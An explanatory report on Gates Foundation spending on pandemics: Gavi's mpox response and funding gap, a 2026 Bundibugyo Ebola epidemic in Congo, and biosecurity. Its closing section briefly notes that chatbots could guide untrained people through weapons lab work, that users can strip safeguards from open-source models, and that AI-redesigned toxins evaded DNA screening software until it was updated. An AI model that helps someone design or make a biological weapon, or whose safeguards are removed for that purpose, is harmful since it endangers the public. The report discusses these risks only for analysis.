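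Mpox tested the First Response Fund almost immediately. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 14 August 2024, as the disease spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours. On 18 September, Gavi agreed to buy 500,000 doses from the Danish manufacturer Bavarian Nordic. According to ABC News' *Global vaccine alliance GAVI to buy 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine*, the full cost, including transport and vaccination, was $50 million, which was $100 a dose and a tenth of the fund.

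The deal showed that Gavi no longer had to raise money before it could place an order, and its chief executive, Sania Nishtar, presented it as evidence that the world had learned from COVID-19. But the first doses to arrive in Congo were donations. Gavi (2024) reported that the European Union sent 215,000 in early September and the manufacturer gave 15,460 more. WHO had approved the vaccine for purchase by UN agencies only five days before Gavi's deal, so approval delayed the purchase longer than money did. Mpox was also an easier case than COVID-19, because a vaccine developed against smallpox was already on sale. In an outbreak of an unknown virus, the First Response Fund could not buy a vaccine until researchers had developed one.

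Gavi pays for vaccine stockpiles so that doses can be sent quickly to outbreaks. The stockpiles cover Ebola, cholera, meningococcal disease and yellow fever, and in July 2025 the board approved funding for an mpox stockpile. A study presented to Gavi's board in 2025 estimated that emergency vaccination had reduced deaths in past outbreaks by nearly 60%. The study, which Gavi supported, modelled what would have happened without vaccines.

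When India stopped exporting COVID-19 vaccines, African countries had almost no manufacturers of their own to turn to. Gavi therefore set up the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which pays African manufacturers up to $1 billion in total as they reach agreed milestones, such as WHO approval of a vaccine. European donors have pledged nearly €800 million of this. Because the payments come after the work, manufacturers must first find money to build and run their factories. In June 2025 Gavi and MedAccess, a British social finance company, agreed to explore up to $50 million in guarantees to help them raise this money.

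Most of the vaccines the programme supports are for routine use, since a factory needs steady orders to stay open between pandemics. Biovac, a South African company, will make a pneumococcal vaccine with technology from India's Biological E. In December 2025 Gavi extended the programme to vaccines against mpox, tuberculosis and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of pneumonia in infants. UNICEF hopes that African manufacturers will supply up to 20% of the continent's demand for eight key vaccines by 2035, so the programme offers little protection against a pandemic in the next few years.

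### Gavi's shortfall and the American dispute

In June 2020, a summit hosted by Britain raised $8.8 billion for Gavi for 2021–2025, exceeding the target of $7.4 billion. The next summit, held in Brussels on 25 June 2025, raised more than $9 billion for 2026–2030, short of the $11.9 billion target (Gavi, 2025). The Gates Foundation, which hosted the summit with the European Union, pledged $1.6 billion.

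The foundation had pledged the same amount in 2020. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between the two summits, so the new pledge is worth about $1.3 billion in 2020 dollars, a fifth less than the earlier one. The foundation's commitments to Gavi over 25 years come to about $7.7 billion.

A large part of the shortfall came from the United States. DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period* reports that in June 2024 the country promised Gavi at least $1.58 billion over five years. But at the time of the Brussels summit, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it would give nothing more, claiming without evidence that Gavi ignored vaccine safety. He objected in part to thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that WHO's reviews have found harmless in the small doses used in some vaccines.

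Congress nevertheless approved $600 million for Gavi for 2025 and 2026, but the State Department withheld it. The money would have expired on 30 September 2026, according to CIDRAP's *State Department agrees to reinstate vaccine funding for Gavi*. Senators pressed for its release, and Gavi began to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal. On 29 July 2026 the State Department agreed to release the money. It expects to return to Gavi's board and will make later support depend on performance and reform, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. It also will not allow its money to pass through Gavi to WHO.

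Gavi had already revised its plans by then. Its 2026–2030 programme was expected to cost $13 billion, with a funding gap of about $3 billion, according to internal documents cited in Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps*. In December 2025 the board settled on a budget of about $10 billion. The Star's *Gavi to send vaccines cash directly to Kenya* (2025) reported that it lowered planned spending on the outbreak stockpiles by $200 million and halved a $200 million reserve for unexpected vaccine purchases. The stockpile cut was to a forecast, so it does not show how many fewer doses the stockpiles will hold. Gavi also reduced its staff and its support for WHO and UNICEF, on which it relies in an outbreak.

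The board has protected some emergency work. In July 2026 it approved $250 million for the Gavi Resilience Mechanism, which can respond to outbreaks that the stockpiles do not cover and to other crises in fragile countries, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* (2026). It also added $189 million for manufacturing in Africa, mostly to buy vaccines made there. In November, GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, announced up to $214 million for Gavi's malaria vaccines. Even if GiveWell's money and the American $600 million came on top of the $10 billion, Gavi would be about $1 billion below its original target.

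### Why Gavi gets so much more

The foundation's current pledge to Gavi averages $320 million a year. Its $15 million for the Pandemic Fund, spread over the three years to June 2025, averages $5 million a year, one sixty-fourth as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in what the foundation spends on pandemics, because most of Gavi's work is routine vaccination. The Resilience Mechanism, for example, accounts for about 2.5% of Gavi's budget. The same percentage of the foundation's yearly contribution to Gavi would be $8 million, which is still more than the foundation gave the Pandemic Fund. The foundation also pays for surveillance and vaccine research directly.

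At the 2025 summit, Bill Gates justified the money for Gavi by its results, saying, "I don't know of anything with a higher impact per dollar". Gavi expects to prevent 8 to 9 million deaths between 2026 and 2030, and researchers can estimate the effect of a measles or pneumonia vaccine from years of trials and disease records. The Pandemic Fund has no comparable figure. A good laboratory may go years without an epidemic to stop, and if it does stop one, people may never learn that an epidemic was possible. A donor that compares programmes by measured deaths prevented will therefore tend to choose Gavi, even if preparedness is equally valuable.

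The foundation also thinks governments should pay some costs, as it has said of WHO's budget. National laboratories and disease reporting are public services that every country needs permanently, and the Pandemic Fund was designed to draw money from treasuries. This helps explain the foundation's small contribution to the fund, but it sometimes supports similar work on a larger scale. The Global Financing Facility's *The GFF Welcomes Renewed Commitment from the Gates Foundation* (2025) reports that the foundation pledged $100 million to the facility in December 2025. The facility helps governments strengthen health systems for women and children.

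By 2025 there was also a practical reason not to give the Pandemic Fund more. It held $1.6 billion in cash, $975 million of it not yet assigned to any project, and had earned $169 million in investment income, 11 times what the foundation gave. Another $15 million would not have sped up its work. But the fund had no such surplus when the foundation made its first pledge in 2022, so the foundation's preference for measurable results and its view of what governments should pay for better explain why that pledge was small.

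## Disease surveillance, the Ebola epidemic of 2026 and deliberate outbreaks

The Gates Foundation has put little money into the Pandemic Fund, but it pays directly for laboratories and the people who look for outbreaks. Since May 2026, an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has tested this kind of work. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. No vaccine or treatment was approved for Bundibugyo virus when the epidemic began.

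### Surveillance grants since COVID-19

In October 2020 the foundation joined Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, in a four-year, $100 million programme to bring genetic sequencing to national laboratories. Sequencing, which reads a pathogen's genetic code, can identify a virus that standard tests miss and help show whether two patients belong to the same chain of infection. The partners included Microsoft and two makers of sequencing machines, so the foundation contributed only part of the total.

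Since 2015, the foundation has funded Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance (CHAMPS), a network that investigates why children die. With the parents' consent, staff take small needle samples from a child's organs soon after death. Laboratories test the samples for many pathogens, and a panel of experts decides what killed the child. The method is too slow to provide early warning of outbreaks, but it finds causes of death that would otherwise go unrecorded and keeps skilled laboratory staff at work between epidemics.

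The foundation's support for WHO has mattered more since the United States left. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had given WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other contributor. In May 2025 member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. The foundation, previously the second-largest contributor overall, is now at or near the top, although Germany gave slightly more in 2022–23. However, the foundation's grants are earmarked and cannot replace American dues.

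### How a sample becomes an alert

A health worker is usually the first to notice an Ebola outbreak, when several people die of a similar illness. The worker sends blood samples to the nearest laboratory that can test them. Most laboratories use PCR, a method that detects a chosen stretch of genetic code and can therefore miss a related virus. If the result is negative but doctors still suspect Ebola, the sample goes to a national laboratory with more tests and sequencing machines. That laboratory reports to the health ministry, which must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that the event could be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's Director-General then consults an expert committee and decides whether to declare one.

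In 2026 this chain failed at the first laboratory. The earliest patient identified so far, a man in Ituri province in the north-east, fell ill on 24 April and died four days later, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Ebola epidemic*. LabMedica, a trade publication, gives 24 April as the date of the first known death. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested early samples only for the Zaire virus and did not find it. Samples then had to travel more than 1,000 kilometres to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, the Institut National de Recherche Biomédicale (INRB).

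On 5 May WHO received a report of an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. The INRB identified Bundibugyo virus ten days later, on 15 May, according to WHO AFRO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026). WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 May.

The diagnosis came three weeks after the first known illness, and the declaration followed two days later. The virus had probably been spreading for longer, since the Red Cross believes that three of its workers caught it on 27 March while handling bodies in Mongbwalu. The DRC had confirmed eight cases by 15 May. On 20 May, Imperial College London (2026) estimated the size of the outbreak using two independent methods. Both suggested that many cases had gone undetected, and the researchers could not rule out a total above 1,000.

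### The course of the epidemic

The epidemic soon became the largest in the country's history. The DRC counts below come from Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC’s Ebola Outbreak* (2026), Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026), and two editions of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | – |
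| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 24 September | 7,820 | 3,779 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

New cases averaged about 570 a week in August and about 480 a week from then until December. The epidemic had stopped accelerating, but WHO still described transmission as high and sustained, and on 18 November it kept the PHEIC in force. Health workers were following up 79 to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Follow-up was lowest in Nord-Kivu, where armed conflict hampers health teams and people seek treatment very late.

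The virus crossed into Uganda early, but the country declared its outbreak over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Its foreign minister credited political leadership, a prepared health system, public trust and cooperation with neighbours.

### Who paid, and when

The Gates Foundation (2026) committed $15 million in May, divided equally among Africa CDC, WHO's African office and WHO's headquarters. The money was for coordination and cross-border surveillance, support to countries, and the purchase of tests and supplies.

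The foundation made at least four further grants, worth $9.4 million:

- $1.4 million in June to Resolve to Save Lives, an American health organisation, for training and rapid financing, according to the Gates Foundation's *Resolve to Save Lives* (2026).
- $3.5 million in August to the INRB for sequencing, wastewater surveillance and tests that health workers can use near the patient. The Gates Foundation's *Institut National de Recherche Biomédicale (INRB)* (2026) gives the grant 28 months.
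- $3.5 million in August for rapid testing and the transport of samples in several African countries, in the Gates Foundation's *African Society for Laboratory Medicine NPC* (2026).
- $1 million in August to help countries introduce reliable Ebola tests, in the Gates Foundation's *Clinton Health Access Initiative Inc* (2026).

Most of this money falls outside the foundation's budget line for pandemic preparedness. Only the grant to Resolve to Save Lives is labeled "Pneumonia & Pandemic Preparedness". The database lists the original $15 million under "Research and Learning Opportunities" (Gates Foundation, *World Health Organization Regional Office for Africa*, 2026) and the three August grants under diagnostics and genomics.

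Other institutions supplied much larger sums:

| Source of money | Announced in 2026 | Amount (US$ million) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | May to August | 24.4 | Coordination, supplies, testing |
| Gavi | May and August | Up to 57 | Vaccines, outbreak response |
| CEPI | June | More than 60 | Vaccine development |
| Pandemic Fund | June | Up to 220.6 | Surveillance, laboratories, staff |
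| All funders together | By late September | About 2,900 | The whole response |

On 29 May, Gavi promised up to $50 million from its First Response Fund, the most its chief executive can approve without the board (Gavi, 2026). It set aside $40 million of this to help manufacturers prepare for large-scale production before trials had shown whether a vaccine worked. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* explains that Bundibugyo outbreaks are too rare and irregular to give companies a dependable market, so no vaccine against the virus was at an advanced stage of development. CEPI paid for work on three candidates, one of which uses the same technology as Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire virus.

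In August, early data suggested that Ervebo itself might give some protection against Bundibugyo. Gavi paid $7 million for 70,000 doses, which could come from the stockpile it already funded. It announced another $6 million on the same day, but according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *GAVI commits additional funding for Ebola response* (2026), this was part of the $50 million promised in May. Little of the First Response Fund can be traced to the Gates Foundation, because much of it was COVAX money.

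Most of the Pandemic Fund's contribution was not new money either. According to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026), up to $175.7 million, or 80%, was to come from active projects in the DRC and eight other countries, if they asked to redirect their grants. The other $44.9 million was to go to Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo through faster approval of projects still in preparation. Redirecting grants is quicker than raising money, but it takes funds from the work the board had approved them for.

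In September the United States convened a meeting of foreign ministers in New York that brought total commitments for the epidemic to about $2.9 billion, including $700 million in new pledges. Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) describes the total as commitments in cash and in kind, so it does not show how much had been spent. The European Union committed €500 million and the World Bank more than $433 million. The United States was the largest funder despite having left WHO. Africa CDC puts its contribution at $886 million, while Cullinan gives a similar figure plus a September pledge of $267 million.

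The foundation's $24.4 million is about 0.8% of the $2.9 billion. The foundation has since joined the Wellcome Trust in supporting research on treatments, tests and surveillance through a European-African programme. Together they raised the programme's Ebola budget from €4 million to €15.8 million, according to Global Health EDCTP3's *Four new projects launched to respond to Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

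### What the epidemic says about earlier spending

Although the Democratic Republic of Congo has long experience of Ebola, it was unprepared for this form of the disease, which Ituri's provincial laboratory could not identify. A test in Bunia that detected more forms of Ebola might have saved two weeks or more. The foundation's August grants address that weakness, but they came three months after the diagnosis and last from one year to more than two, so much of their benefit will come in later outbreaks.

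It is harder to say whether earlier preparedness money helped. The INRB identified the virus, and the diagnosis would have taken even longer without a capable national laboratory. Uganda's success also fits the case for preparedness. But Uganda faced imported cases after the world had been warned, while the DRC faced weeks of hidden spread in a conflict zone, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of spending. The Pandemic Fund's experience does not settle the question either, because it offered to redirect money that its projects had not yet used.

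The case for funding vaccines in advance is stronger. Wellcome argues that developers could move quickly because earlier investment had produced vaccine technologies they could adapt. That is plausible, but adapting a technology after an outbreak starts still leaves people unprotected for months. In *The Lancet*, the heads of Africa CDC and the Wellcome Trust and their co-authors called for permanent funding to develop and stockpile tests, treatments and vaccines before a crisis. According to allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), they complained that money for the response was still slow to arrive and depended on emergency appeals. Both organisations have an interest in such funding, but the course of the epidemic supports them. By the time of the New York meeting, $2.2 billion of the $2.9 billion had already been promised, and the DRC had more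 than 7,000 cases.

### Deliberate and engineered outbreaks

In 2017, Bill Gates returned to his 2015 warning about bioterrorism, telling the Munich Security Conference that a fast-moving airborne pathogen could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year. In his annual letter of January 2026, he wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

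AI could help an attacker in two ways. A general chatbot could guide someone with little training through laboratory work, and a specialised model could design new proteins or genetic sequences. Open-source models are a particular concern because users can remove the developer's safeguards.

Much of what the foundation funds would help in an outbreak of any origin, including a deliberate one. Health workers have to notice the first patients, laboratories have to identify the pathogen, and countries need a way to deliver vaccines. Sequencing is especially useful because a standard test might fail to detect an engineered virus, just as one failed to detect Bundibugyo in Bunia.

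Preventing an attack takes different work, known as biosecurity, such as DNA synthesis screening. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Screening software compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether a customer with a suspicious order has a legitimate reason for it. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that such software could miss AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned toxins would be harmful.

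Biosecurity also includes guarding laboratories, limiting what AI models will help with, and investigating where an outbreak came from. Governments pay for much of this. The leading private donor is Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, set up an international body in 2024 to improve DNA screening.

The Gates Foundation plays a smaller part in this field. It funded the first Global Health Security Index with Open Philanthropy and the Robertson Foundation. The index, published in 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks, including laboratory safety and security. It ranked the United States and Britain first and second, but both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19, so a high score did not guarantee a good response. The foundation's 2025 accounts have no outbreak-related line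 named for biosecurity, though individual biosecurity grants may fall under pandemic preparedness.

The foundation has good reasons to keep concentrating on diseases that kill now. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, nearly 100 times the Ebola epidemic's toll by early December 2026. The foundation also prefers measurable results, and nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented. Its experience is in poorer countries, while many of the companies and laboratories that biosecurity measures must reach are in rich ones.

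The choice between funding biosecurity and funding malaria work depends on the probability of an attack as well as its death toll. If an attack that would kill 30 million people had a 2% chance each year, its expected toll would be 600,000 deaths a year, about the same as malaria's. At a 0.1% chance, it would be 30,000 deaths. Nobody knows the true probability, and the choice also depends on how far an extra dollar would reduce it. Biosecurity has few large private donors, so a modest grant could make more difference there than in malaria, which the foundation already funds with hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
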